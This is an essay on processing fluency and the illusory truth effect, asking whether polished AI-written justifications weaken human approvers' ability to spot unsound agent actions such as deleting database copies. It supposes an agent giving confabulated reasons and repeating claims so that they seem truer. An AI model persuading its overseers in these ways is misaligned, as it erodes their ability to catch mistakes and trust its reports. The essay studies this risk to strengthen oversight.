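# Processing fluency as a truth cue and polished machine-written justifications

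## What processing fluency is, and the question about machine-written justifications

Processing fluency is how easy it feels to take in a piece of information. Psychologists study it because people use it to judge things they cannot check directly, including whether a statement is true. The truth effect is the tendency to judge a statement as truer when it is repeated or otherwise made easier to process. This matters in practice now that AI language models write many of the requests and reports people act on. These models write smoothly whether or not their reasoning is sound, so readers who once took clumsy writing as a warning may no longer get one.

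Suppose a company lets an AI agent, a language model that can run commands, look after its servers. Before it does anything irreversible, the agent must get approval from a person, the approver. It wants to delete three copies of a database that it says nobody uses. It could write, "Delete 3 copies of orders database. Is from migration, migration finish already. No reads in access log, 30 days. Disk 91 percent full now, deleting give space." Or it could write, "I recommend deleting three copies of the orders database. They date from a migration that has since finished, and the access log contains no reads from the past 30 days. Removing them would free space on a disk that is now 91 percent full."

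Both versions make the same claims, and neither establishes what the copies are for. A copy kept for emergencies would also go unread for 30 days, so the approver can't tell from either text whether the proposal is sound, meaning that it would be right to carry it out given the facts. What should the approver conclude from the difference in prose?

If two engineers had written the two requests, a reader could reasonably infer a little from the difference in writing quality. The first engineer may have been in a hurry or working in a second language, but may also have understood the system poorly. If a language model wrote both, and wrote the first badly only because someone told it to, the reader can infer nothing from the difference.

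Each of these texts is a justification, which is text that someone offers to persuade another person that an answer or a proposed action is right. It need not describe how the agent arrived at the proposal. The agent might have picked the three copies because their names contained an old date, and only then come up with the point about the access log. That point would be confabulated reasoning, meaning reasons that fit a conclusion and seem to have led to it but did not. The proposal can still be sound, which is another reason to judge the quality of the action separately from the quality of the text.

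### Where the feeling of ease comes from

Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, trace ease of processing to repetition, familiar structure, and perceptual and linguistic features of the material. Repetition is the best-known source. In one procedure they describe, words emerge slowly from behind a visual mask, and people press a button as soon as they can identify each one. They identify words they have met before sooner than new ones. Helpful perceptual features include clear print, such as letters that contrast strongly with their background. Helpful linguistic features include rhyme, regular spelling, and sentences that prepare the reader for their last word. For example, "trail" is easier to take in after a clause about lost hikers than after one about a company's building project.

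Coherence of content is another source of fluency, and it has a direct logical tie to truth. Suppose a text says that the Earth is the third planet from the Sun and that Venus is nearer the Sun than the Earth. A reader will stumble if the text then says that Venus is fourth, and with good reason, since at least one of the three statements must be false. A request to delete "unused" copies would be hard to read for a similar reason if it also mentioned a nightly report that draws on them, because the copies would then be in use.

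Reber and Unkelbach note that people seem unable to distinguish between ease that comes from different sources. An approver who finds a request easy to follow has a single feeling of ease, and may not know whether it comes from how the reasons fit together or how the sentences are written.

Ease also depends on the reader. A database administrator needs less effort than a manager to read the same request, and both need more at the end of a long shift. Ease depends, too, on what the reader is used to. *Fluency, prediction and motivation*, a paper on aesthetic judgement, separates perceptual fluency (recognising the thing at all) from conceptual fluency (working out what it means), and absolute ease from ease relative to something else. Unkelbach and Greifeneder (2013), in *A general model of fluency effects in judgment and decision making*, mainly emphasise relative ease. They argue that people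 notice ease when it differs from what they expected or from other things they are processing. People don't usually notice how easily they recognise their own family, for example. An approver who has read a hundred equally smooth requests may therefore feel nothing in particular about the next one.

### Ease, polish and readability

The word "fluent" causes confusion because AI researchers often use it to describe a text, while psychologists use it to describe a reader's experience. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) contains instructions for a judge comparing the fluency of two texts. Under those instructions, a dense scientific abstract can be fully fluent even if it is hard to understand, and a false sentence can be fluent if it reads smoothly. Here, "polish" similarly means correct grammar, orderly structure and an assured tone,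 whatever the content.

Polished writing and easy reading are different things. An immunology abstract may have faultless grammar and an exemplary structure, but an outsider will still need three readings to understand it, while an immunologist will understand it at once. Unpolished writing can also be easy to read. Anyone who works with the database will immediately understand "dont delete copy 2, finance still using it".

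Readability is different again: it is how simple a text is by a formula. The Flesch Reading Ease score, a common one, is

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word),

and higher scores mean simpler text. Take the sentence "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died." It has nine words of one syllable each, so it scores about 113, well above the 90 that usually marks very easy text. It is also grammatical (the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat, the rat died). Most readers have to stop and take it apart. Shuffling the nine words into nonsense would leave the score unchanged, since the formula takes no account of their order.

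Printing statements in a paler colour changes how easily people process them, but not their polish or readability. Scoring texts with Flesch's formula measures their readability, but not how they felt to readers or how competent they looked. Applying a finding about one of these properties to another therefore requires further argument.

### Cues and what they are worth

Approvers usually cannot observe soundness directly, so they infer it from features they can observe, called cues. Unkelbach and Greifeneder take the idea from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, whose "lens model" describes a person judging a hidden property through a set of imperfect indicators. School grades, for example, are a cue to intelligence. In vision, overlap is a perfect cue to depth because an object that covers part of another is always nearer. Texture is only a fair cue because it looks denser with distance but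 also varies for other reasons. Unkelbach and Greifeneder consider felt ease a fallible cue.

The lens model distinguishes how closely a cue tracks the hidden property from how much weight people give the cue. Ideally, the weight depends on how closely the cue tracks the property. Unkelbach and Greifeneder think a mismatch between the two can rightly be called a bias. The worry about machine-written justifications is that fluency now tracks truth less closely, but people still give it as much weight as before.

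Cue validity, the first of these quantities, has several definitions in psychology. The most useful one for this purpose is the likelihood ratio: how often the cue appears with sound proposals, divided by how often it appears with unsound ones. A ratio of 1 means the cue is worthless, however common it is. The ratio then goes straight into Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. In the odds form that LessWrong's *Bayes' rule*, an online guide, sets out, it reads

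posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose 80 of every 100 proposals from a company's engineers are sound, so the prior odds that a proposal is sound are 4 to 1. Suppose also that 90 percent of the sound proposals and 60 percent of the unsound ones are written in smooth prose, and the rest in halting prose. Smooth prose then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises the odds to 6 to 1, or about an 86 percent chance that the proposal is sound. Halting prose has a likelihood ratio of one quarter (10 percent divided by 40 percent), which lowers the odds to even.

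If a language model writes all the requests and 99 percent of them are smooth, whether sound or not, the ratio for smooth prose is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1. An approver with the old habits still puts the chance that a smooth request is sound at 86 percent instead of the correct 80, which is a small error. The larger loss is that halting prose no longer helps the approver find unsound requests. It used to pick out 8 of the 20 unsound requests for a second look, along with 8 of the 80 sound ones, but it picks out almost none of the unsound requests when the model writes them.

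### Discrimination and acceptance bias

An approver can fail to tell good proposals from bad ones, or can be too ready or too reluctant to approve proposals in general. Signal detection theory, a statistical framework that psychologists first applied to perception, measures these two problems separately. It assumes that each proposal gives the approver an impression of how sound it is, and that the approver accepts the proposal if that impression is strong enough to pass a threshold. It also assumes that sound proposals leave stronger impressions on average, though some unsound proposals leave stronger impressions than some sound ones.

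Let H be the share of sound proposals that the approver accepts and F the share of unsound ones. Let z(p) be the point on a standard normal curve with a proportion p of the curve below it, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then, with the formulas that Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the average impressions that sound and unsound proposals leave, in standard deviations. At zero the approver cannot tell them apart. Acceptance bias, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between those averages, and a negative c means a readiness to say yes regardless of soundness. (Some authors drop the minus sign, as Stanislaw and Todorov warn, and then the meaning is reversed.)

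An example about memory for faces in Wixted's *Signal Detection Theory* (2026) applies directly to approving proposals. Two approvers each see 100 sound and 100 unsound proposals. One accepts 84 of the sound and 16 of the unsound; the other accepts 98 and 50. Both have a d′ of about 2. The table compares them with an imaginary approver who judges by prose alone and whose figures are the invented ones from above.

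| Approver | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.84 | 0.16 | about 2 | 0 |
| Ready to say yes | 0.98 | 0.50 | about 2 | about −1 |
| Goes by prose alone, human authors | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| Goes by prose alone, machine author | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | −2.3 |

A justification that turned the balanced approver into the ready one would raise acceptances from 100 to 148 out of 200 and triple the number of unsound actions that go through. The approver would be no better at telling sound actions from unsound ones. This happens whenever a text makes every proposal look better by the same amount. A justification can improve judgement only if it contains something that sound proposals have more often than unsound ones, such as the name of a colleague who confirmed that the copies are surplus and whom the approver can ring.

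Simple accuracy can hide all this. When half the proposals are sound, the ready approver is right 74 percent of the time and the balanced one 84 percent. When 95 percent are sound, the ready approver is right about 96 percent of the time and the balanced one still 84 percent, so approving more often looks like better judgement even though it lets through three times as many bad actions. The acceptance rate for sound proposals is even less informative on its own, since someone who approves everything scores 100 percent.

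Stanislaw and Todorov explain that d′ is independent of bias only if the impressions follow normal distributions with equal spread for both kinds of proposal, and they call the equal-spread assumption particularly suspect. When the spreads differ, d′ can change just because readiness to say yes has changed.

Researchers have begun to apply this framework to AI. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use it to study people who must spot inaccurate or unfair outputs. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), which concerns simulated people in social science, describes the problem of fluent justifications as the human evaluator's failure to distinguish valid from invalid decisions. Because high plausibility ratings for invalid decisions could come from leniency alone, it proposes a score that depends on how reliably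 evaluators rate valid decisions above invalid ones.

### The argument in four premises

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) call the worry the "Fluency Trap" in *Beyond "Made with AI"*. Articulate prose used to take education and editorial labour, so polish was a signal of competence, though an imperfect one. Language models have removed almost all of that effort, but readers still trust polished text as though it took the same work. The argument also applies to people who review proposals.

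1. Reviewers treat ease and polish as signs that a proposal is sound.
2. Among human authors these signs carry some information.
3. In machine-written text they carry much less.
4. Reviewers neither adjust to the change nor find a substitute for the lost signs.

The conclusion is that reviewers are worse at telling sound proposals from unsound ones (their d′ is lower) when a machine wrote the justification than when a person did.

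All four premises are empirical, and any of them could be false. Approvers who know databases may look at the log and ignore the prose. Clumsy prose may never have been much of a warning among human authors, and heeding it may have mostly penalised people who write in a second language, in which case little is lost if it stops being useful. Or a model's prose may get worse when its reasoning goes wrong, in a way readers could learn to notice.

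The fourth premise covers two remedies, adjusting and finding a substitute. A reviewer who adjusts by giving the prose no weight removes the unearned trust but does not recover the information the prose used to provide. Only a substitute, such as a list of the services that still connect to the three copies, can make up for that loss.

For reviewers who do not adjust, the damage depends on how uniform the machine's prose is. If every request is equally smooth, the smoothness raises every impression by the same amount, which lowers c and leaves d′ dependent on the remaining cues. If smoothness varies for reasons unrelated to soundness, it adds noise to the reviewer's impressions and d′ falls further. So a finding that people accept more proposals when the text is smooth would support the first premise but leave the conclusion open. An experiment that shows a justification to some approvers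 and hides it from others measures discrimination if it includes both sound and unsound proposals. But it compares machine-written text with no text, while the conclusion compares it with human-written text.

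## Whether statements seem truer when they are easier to process

The first premise of the argument is that reviewers treat ease and polish as signs that a proposal is sound. Psychologists have mostly tested a narrower claim, that people judge single statements truer when the statements are easier to take in. They usually use trivia that participants are unlikely to know, so that participants must rely mostly on how the statement feels. Experimenters have made such statements easier by repeating them, printing them more clearly and changing their wording. The evidence is strong for repetition but thinner for the other methods, which matters here because polish is mostly in the wording.

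### Repetition

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino ran the first experiment in 1977. College students rated the validity of plausible statements on a seven-point scale, in three sessions two weeks apart. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a paper on whether the truth effect extends to opinions, gives two examples, a true statement that in Malaysia a man jailed for drunkenness takes his wife to jail with him and a false one that only technically advanced societies have divorce. Some statements were repeated in every session, while others were new each time. The average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7, and it rose for both true and false statements.

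Most later experiments fit this into one sitting. Participants first read a set of statements, often while rating how interesting they are. They then judge the truth of a longer list that mixes the old statements with new ones. The truth effect is the average truth rating of the old statements minus that of the new ones. To compare experiments that use different rating scales, researchers divide that difference by the standard deviation of the ratings and call the result d, or g after a small-sample correction.

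Dechêne and colleagues pooled 51 studies of the illusory truth effect in a 2010 meta-analysis. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021), in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, give its two main results as d = 0.39 "within items", which compares ratings of the same statement before and after repetition, and d = 0.50 "between items", which compares repeated statements with new ones in the same test. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 366 effects from 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found g = 0.37, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. Because they left out within-item comparisons, their estimate is best compared with the older 0.50, and it is about a quarter lower.

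Much of the difference probably comes from a correction for small-study effects. Small studies tended to report larger effects than big ones, which is what happens when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Ye and colleagues corrected for this by estimating what a perfectly precise study would find. In their supplement, they put the pooled effect at 0.57 before the correction.

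Henderson and colleagues had already found a suspiciously high rate of positive results. Of the 181 studies they catalogued, 129 reported an overall test of repetition, and 124 of those reported a positive result. Even if all those effects were real, the studies would have needed an average 96 percent chance of detecting them, while estimates for psychology as a whole are below 50 percent. Henderson and colleagues had planned their own meta-analysis but gave it up after a trial run on papers from the 2010 meta-analysis, because those papers often reported too little to calculate the effect size without strong assumptions. Only 26 percent of the studies they then catalogued gave the spread of the ratings behind the main averages. Ye and colleagues estimated such missing values, including 136 standard deviations. When they used the highest and lowest plausible values instead, the overall effect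 ranged only from 0.35 to 0.44. It seems safe to believe that repetition makes statements seem truer, but the exact size of the effect is less certain.

It is also unclear how far the effect extends beyond the laboratory. According to Henderson and colleagues, three quarters of the studies used trivia and more than half tested students. All the published studies came from 12 Western countries, nearly half from the United States. Eighty-two percent repeated statements word for word, which rarely happens in ordinary life, and only 4 percent repeated the gist in other words.

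Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.63 when statements were reworded on repetition and 0.36 when they were repeated verbatim. The difference was not statistically reliable, since only 16 effects involved rewording, but it gives no sign that the effect depends on seeing the same words. The effect was only 0.17 for news headlines, compared with 0.41 for plain statements. Ye and colleagues suggest that the look of social media may make readers wary. An approver reading a request to delete something might be wary too.

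Repetition also increases belief in false statements about as much as in true ones. The effect was 0.46 for true statements and 0.33 for false ones, again without a reliable difference. In signal detection terms, repetition mainly changes acceptance bias. If an agent tells an approver on Monday and again on Thursday that nothing reads the three database copies, the approver may find the claim more credible whether or not it is true.

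### Clear print

Repetition may make a claim more believable for reasons other than ease, because a claim that someone has met twice may have come from two people, which would be a reason to believe it. Print colour has nothing to do with whether a statement about geography is true, so if changing the colour changes belief, the likely cause is how easy the statement is to read.

Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed participants statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. Participants judged the highly visible statements true more often than chance, but judged the moderately visible ones true at chance level. The effect was small (d of about 0.13). Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke (2008) argued that a change in ease matters more than the level of ease, so that a clear statement seems especially true after a run of faint ones.

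Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two experiments to try to reproduce the effect of colour contrast on truth judgements. They varied how many faint or clear statements appeared in a row, and in one condition they added a phase for calibrating the colours. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so the manipulation worked, but neither the level of contrast nor an unexpected switch in it changed their truth judgements. Aktepe and Heck then combined their data with the published studies in a meta-analysis and concluded that the effect of contrast may be less robust than previously thought. They did not rule out an effect, but if people took every kind of ease as a sign of truth, the easier reading in these experiments should have changed their judgements.

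A possible explanation is that people use some kinds of ease only for some judgements. Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, tested this by varying repetition and contrast together. In their first experiment, 264 online participants rated how interesting 28 trivia statements were. They then saw 56 statements in a new font, half of them new and half paraphrases of the old ones. For instance, a statement that the second of Gulliver's travels led to Brobdingnag was reworded to describe Brobdingnag as the second place he went to. Each statement had either high or low contrast with its background. Some participants judged whether the statements were true and others whether they were pretty, both on a six-point scale.

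The second experiment had 102 participants, who learned which judgement to make only after the statement had left the screen. Because they could not know beforehand that they would rate a statement's looks, they had no reason to ignore its content. The table shows how much each source of ease raised the average rating.

| Source of ease | Truth, experiment 1 | Truth, experiment 2 | Prettiness, experiment 1 | Prettiness, experiment 2 |
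|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated content | 0.43 | 0.82 | no reliable rise | 0.16 |
| High contrast | 0.10 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 1.28 |

Vogel and colleagues conclude that how easily people understand a statement mainly affects their judgements about its content, while how easily they see it mainly affects their judgements about its appearance. They add that people may rely on the less relevant kind of ease when they have no better cue. If so, experiments that vary only the text's visual contrast exaggerate how much contrast matters in ordinary reading, where people have other cues to use.

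A reviewer of the 2026 meta-analysis objected to this kind of inference in the published *Peer Review File* (2026). To compare two kinds of ease, experimenters would have to adjust the contrast and the repetition until both felt equally easy. Without that step, a result holds only for the specific contrast and repetition they used. The ratings of prettiness answer part of the objection, since the contrast was strong enough to move them by a whole point. But people may dislike faint text on a similar background for reasons that have little to do with ease. So it is plausible that ease of understanding counts for more than ease of seeing, but nobody has yet shown this with the two matched.

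### Rhyme, concrete wording and long words

Changes in wording come closer to what a language model does when it smooths halting prose. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) took unfamiliar rhyming sayings and replaced a word to remove the rhyme, so "Woes unite foes" became "Woes unite enemies". Participants rated the rhyming versions as more accurate descriptions of human behaviour. The advantage shrank when the experimenters told people to separate what a saying claimed from how poetic it was. This fits the idea that people misread a pleasant feeling as a sign of truth and can partly correct for it. Vogel and colleagues list the finding among the effects of ease on judged truth, but a rhyme may also make a sentence sound like an established proverb, which would lend it authority without making it easier to process.

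Concrete wording makes statements seem only very slightly truer, if it does so at all. Hansen and Wänke (2010) compared abstract and concrete versions of trivia statements with the same content. For example, one abstract version called Hamburg the European record holder for the number of bridges, and the concrete version said that in Hamburg one can count the most bridges in Europe. Participants judged the concrete versions more likely to be true. Henderson's doctoral thesis (2021) examined how robust the effects of concrete language and repetition are. Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons (2019) ran a preregistered replication of the concreteness study with nearly 500 people, one sample in person and one online. The effect in each sample was around a tenth of a standard deviation, much smaller than in the original study, and both confidence intervals included zero.

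*Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006), by the psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer, reports experiments on how long words affect readers' judgments of whole passages. In one, Oppenheimer replaced many of the words in personal statements from graduate school applications with the longest synonyms in a thesaurus. Readers were less inclined to admit the applicants whose essays had the longer words. In another, he replaced the long words in a dissertation abstract with short ones, and readers thought the author more intelligent. Readers also thought an author less intelligent after reading a difficult translation of a passage by Descartes than after reading an easier one.

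These readers were judging people, though, and weren't asked whether the passages were true. They may have marked applicants down for showing off, or because words from a thesaurus often don't quite fit. The second explanation applies less to the dissertation abstract, where the long words were the author's own. So shorter words can improve the impression a writer makes. That could well make readers trust a request more, but Oppenheimer didn't measure this.

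### What weakens the effect

Nearly all the work on reducing the truth effect concerns repetition. The most effective ordinary measure is to have people judge truth when they first meet a statement. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.10 when participants did this, with an interval that included zero, compared with 0.42 when they did an unrelated task at first exposure and 0.47 when they just read or listened.

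Approvers might take some comfort from this, as they judge each request when it arrives. But Henderson and colleagues point out that people who have already rated a statement may try to stay consistent with their earlier rating, which would hide the effect of repetition without improving their judgement. The protection also seems to fade after about two days, according to work that Ye and colleagues cite. *"Questioning" the truth effect* (Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini, 2025) describes experiments in which Brashier and colleagues (2020) asked participants to act as fact-checkers while reading falsehoods. This removed the truth effect when participants had the relevant knowledge, but when they did not, the effect was as large as without the instruction.

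Warnings seem to reduce the truth effect slightly at most. In the pooled data of Ye and colleagues, the effect was 0.34 with a warning before first exposure and 0.44 without one, but the difference was not reliable once they allowed for other features of the studies. A warning just before the test made no difference either (0.38 against 0.37). However, Ye and colleagues excluded studies of interventions designed to reduce the effect, so their comparison mostly concerns routine notices that some of the statements are false. Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2017) told participants about the truth effect and urged them to resist it. Mattavelli and colleagues report that this made the effect a little smaller but did not eliminate it. They also mention another experiment in which paying people for accuracy did not eliminate the effect.

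The timing of warnings may also matter. The reviewer quoted above notes in the *Peer Review File* that Jalbert and colleagues (2020) found that warnings worked when given before the first exposure but not at the test, probably because a request to judge truth is itself a sort of warning.

Specific information about a statement reduces the effect much more than general caution does. The supplement by Ye and colleagues reports the effect for each kind of cue participants received. It was 0.43 without any cue and −0.90 when participants learned after the first phase that particular statements were false, meaning that they later judged those statements less true than new ones. Phrases such as "it is unlikely that" before a statement brought the effect to about zero, while plain "false" labels left it at 0.27. Several of these figures are based on ten or fewer effects, so the ranking could easily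 change, but the difference between correcting one claim and warning about claims in general is large.

Mattavelli and colleagues also tested sentences rephrased as questions. In their first experiment, 100 people saw 20 sentences for two and a half seconds each and then judged 40. One group read statements, such as the claim that the world's largest lithium deposits are in Bolivia, and the other read the same content as questions. Repetition had a large effect on the statements (d = 0.87) and no reliable effect on the questions (d = 0.24). Two further experiments with larger samples found a small effect for questions too. In one of them, some participants read questions in the first phase and statements at the test. The effect was still much smaller than usual, so the question form reduces it at least partly when people first read the sentence.

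In the first experiment, people answered about 0.7 seconds faster when a sentence was repeated, with no sign that the effect differed between statements and questions. If faster answers reflect easier processing, repetition made the questions easier to process, as it did the statements, but hardly made them more believable. Together with the results on contrast, this suggests that the effect of ease on belief depends on what readers take the ease to mean. Mattavelli and colleagues offer the related explanation that people have learned to connect frequency with truth much more for things that others assert than for things that others ask.

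### Whether knowledge protects

Fazio and colleagues concluded in 2015 that knowledge does not protect against illusory truth, challenging early researchers' assumption that ease of processing matters only when people don't know the answer. They repeated statements that contradicted common knowledge, such as that a sari is the short pleated skirt that Scots wear. Participants who knew better still rated repeated falsehoods as truer than new ones.

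To find out how this happens, Fazio and colleagues compared two models of the judgement. Let K be the chance that a person retrieves knowledge that settles the matter, F the chance that ease leads the person to answer "true", and G the chance of guessing "true" when neither helps. In the knowledge-first model, people consult ease only if they have retrieved nothing. The chances of answering "true" are then

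true statement: K + (1 − K)[F + (1 − F)G]

false statement: (1 − K)[F + (1 − F)G].

In the ease-first model, people consult their knowledge only if ease has not already decided the matter:

true statement: F + (1 − F)[K + (1 − K)G]

false statement: F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G.

In each model, the first line minus the second gives the difference between how often people accept true statements and false ones. This gap is K in the knowledge-first model, whatever the value of F. In the ease-first model it is (1 − F)K, so it shrinks as ease gains influence. Suppose people know the answer 90 percent of the time and otherwise guess true or false equally often, and repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.2.

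| Model | F | Accept true statements | Accept false statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge first | 0.1 | 95.5% | 5.5% | 90 points |
| Knowledge first | 0.2 | 96% | 6% | 90 points |
| Ease first | 0.1 | 95.5% | 14.5% | 81 points |
| Ease first | 0.2 | 96% | 24% | 72 points |

Heck and Schmidt describe the dispute in much the same way. In the knowledge-first model, repetition shifts response bias among people who lack the knowledge. In the ease-first model, it reduces people's ability to tell true statements from false ones. The second would be considerably worse for an approver, because an easy text could make them overlook a problem they know enough to spot.

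Fazio and colleagues found that the ease-first model fitted their data better. Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, dispute that reading. They argue that the original knowledge-first model had more parameters than the data could determine. They also object to the assumption that people use knowledge equally well to confirm truths and to reject falsehoods, since rejecting takes an extra step. They reanalysed seven existing data sets with a revised model that allowed for this difference, and neither model clearly fitted better. They also point out that Fazio and colleagues counted a falsehood as known if as few as 60 percent of people in a norming sample answered correctly, which leaves considerable doubt about whether participants knew the answer.

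Shechter and Klauer then ran two experiments, with 324 people in all, to distinguish between the models. The first added falsehoods so implausible that almost anyone would reject them. If ease comes first, repetition should increase belief in these about as much as in any other statement. Repetition had a smaller effect on them (d = 0.17) than on plausible falsehoods (d = 0.25) or truths (d = 0.37). The ease-first model fitted these data poorly, and the revised knowledge-first model fitted them well.

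In the second experiment, 126 German students saw a helpful or an irrelevant hint before each statement. One helpful hint, that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not, preceded the false statement that a helicopter is an aeroplane without an engine. Helpful hints made people far better at telling true from false, but they did not reduce the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fitted better than its rival, though this time neither fitted well. Repetition also increased belief in true statements more than in false ones, the opposite of what both models predict.

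I put more weight on the first experiment than on the second, and together their results correct the 2015 claim more than they reverse it. People seem to use what they know before they rely on how easy a statement is to process. But repetition still made plainly absurd statements seem slightly truer, so knowledge doesn't fully protect people from the effect.

How much this helps an approver depends on which facts are in doubt. A database administrator will know that a request is wrong if it misdescribes how backups work, however smoothly it reads. But the administrator may never have known whether the finance department still uses copy 2, so ease of reading can influence their judgment more on that point.

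### Which of these resembles polished prose

Of the things that make a statement easier to process, visual contrast is the least like polished writing. An approval screen normally shows every request in the same legible type, and correcting a request's grammar does not make its letters clearer.

Repetition has the best evidence, but it is a poor stand-in for polish, because rewriting a clumsy sentence does not make its claim familiar to someone who has never seen it. An agent can also repeat a claim in polished prose, for example by saying at both the start and end of a request that the copies are unused, or by giving the same reason in request after request. The experiments on repetition are then relevant to the repeated claim, but they would be just as relevant if the agent wrote it badly.

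The studies of rhyme, concrete wording and short words are closer to polished machine-written justifications, because experimenters changed the wording and tried to keep the content. However, approvers are unlikely to see rhyming justifications, and concrete wording had barely any effect in the larger replication. The word-length experiments are the closest match because people read connected prose and formed an opinion of its quality, but that opinion was about the author.

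An assured tone is also part of polish, and the experiments with questions give limited evidence about its effect. In the first experiment, Mattavelli and colleagues found no reliable difference in judged truth between new sentences phrased as statements and those phrased as questions, so asserting something did not clearly make it more credible on first reading. However, a question is not the same as a hesitant statement, and the comparison involved only 100 people.

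The remaining features are correct grammar and orderly structure, the most obvious differences between the two requests to delete the database copies. None of these experiments tested whether correcting a sentence's grammar makes people believe it more.

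## Why ease is taken as a sign of truth, and how often it is right

Whether the findings on repetition, contrast and wording carry over to polished prose depends partly on why ease affects belief. Psychologists have three main explanations, which all account for most laboratory results but make different predictions about someone who reads only smooth text. That is roughly the position of an approver who receives requests only from a language model.

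### Three explanations

According to feelings-as-information theory, people use their feelings as evidence. Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, lists five things people consider when they judge a claim: whether it fits what they already know, whether it is consistent, whether there is evidence for it, whether other people believe it and whether the source is credible. They can check each of these carefully, which takes effort, or go by how easy the claim is to read. When it is easy to read, they are more likely to answer yes to each question.

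Schwarz illustrates this with an experiment by Weaver and colleagues (2007) on how popular an opinion seems. Participants who watched a recorded group discussion estimated that 57 percent of people shared an opinion if one speaker gave it once, and 72 percent if three speakers gave it. When a single speaker gave it three times, participants estimated 67 percent, almost as high as with three speakers.

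The theory assumes that people notice a feeling more readily than its source. For example, people expected an exercise routine to be harder when the instructions were in a hard-to-read font. Schwarz reports that such effects disappear when people realise that the font caused the difficulty. If so, telling people where their feeling of ease comes from should remove the truth effect. This has only partly worked for repetition. The warnings in Nadarevic and Aßfalg's *Unveiling the truth* reduced the truth effect only after the experimenters added control questions and reminders, and even then did not eliminate it.

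The second explanation, the discrepancy-attribution hypothesis, is that ease matters when it is greater than people expected. Reber and Unkelbach describe the experiment behind it, by Whittlesea and Williams (1998). Participants read real words, pronounceable non-words such as HENSION and awkward ones such as STOFWUS, and later had to say which items on a longer list they had seen before. They most often falsely recognised non-words like HENSION, even though they processed real words most easily. If ease alone created a sense of familiarity, they would have falsely recognised real words most often. People expect to read real words easily but are surprised when a meaningless string reads so well, and participants apparently explained this by supposing that they had seen it before.

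That experiment tested memory. The evidence is weaker for judgments of truth, since Aktepe and Heck could not reproduce the effect of unexpected changes in contrast.

The third explanation is learning. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, proposed that people find from experience that statements that are easy to process tend to be true, and so come to treat ease as a sign of truth. On this view, what ease signals to people depends on what they have learned. Readers of murder mysteries, for instance, learn that the obvious suspect is usually not the murderer.

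These explanations can be combined. Unkelbach and Greifeneder propose that ease affects a judgement only after a person experiences it, attributes it to something relevant, and interprets it. Surprise could determine whether people notice ease, and learning could determine what they take it to mean.

In the referential theory of Unkelbach and Rom (2017), ease accompanies belief but doesn't cause it. As Calio, Nadarevic and Musch (2025) summarise the theory in *Assessing the truth effect's reliability and test–retest stability*, a statement activates related items in memory, and people judge its truth by how many there are and how well they fit together. Repetition adds links between the items, which makes the statement both more believable and easier to process. If this is right, correcting a sentence's grammar should do little for its credibility unless it helps the reader connect the ideas.

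### What happens when every text is smooth

Suppose an approver reads a hundred requests a week, all equally easy to read. If people simply use the feeling of ease as a cue to truth, every request gains the same amount of credibility. This makes the approver more likely to accept requests overall, but doesn't change their ability to tell sound requests from unsound ones.

If the gain depends on surprise, it disappears once the approver expects requests to read smoothly. A halting request would then stand out, and an easy one might too if it covered something the approver expected to find difficult, such as an obscure part of the storage system.

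If people have learned to connect ease with truth, the approver brings that habit from earlier reading and keeps it until experience changes it. For that to happen, the approver has to find out which approved deletions were mistakes. This may take months, until someone needs the missing copy, or never happen. And because all the requests read smoothly, the approver can learn how often smooth requests are unsound but not whether halting ones are unsound more often.

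Schwarz thinks people respond more to changes in ease than to steady ease, so he wouldn't quite predict a constant gain. He points out that effects are larger in experiments where each participant sees both easy and difficult material than in those where separate groups see one or the other. Most experiments on the truth effect mix old and new statements, so they probably overstate the effect of ease on someone who reads only material that is equally easy to process.

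### Training people to distrust ease

Unkelbach tested the learning explanation by trying to reverse what people had learned. In the training phase of his second experiment, participants judged obviously true or false statements, such as the claim that Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher, and then learned whether they were right. In one condition, the true statements were always in faint colours and the false ones in strong colours. Participants then judged obscure statements without feedback, such as the claim that Methuselah was Noah's grandfather. After this training, they judged the faint statements true more often than the clear ones. When training had instead paired clear print with truth, they judged the clear statements true more often, as people usually do.

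These effects were large. *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* (Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello, 2015) puts them between d = 1.09 and d = 1.65, compared with 0.13 in the original study of contrast. In a third experiment, Unkelbach trained people with contrast and tested them with repetition. The reversal carried over, and new statements seemed truer than repeated ones. This suggested that people had learned something about ease in general, and not only about contrast.

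Silva and colleagues found a more limited reversal. In their first experiment, 45 students judged 60 obvious statements and got feedback. The false statements were always in clear print for some students, and always ones they had read earlier for others. The training with print worked as before, and students later judged 51 percent of faint statements true and about 46 percent of clear ones. The training with repetition did not reverse the effect of repetition, and students still judged 62 percent of repeated statements true, against 54 percent of new ones.

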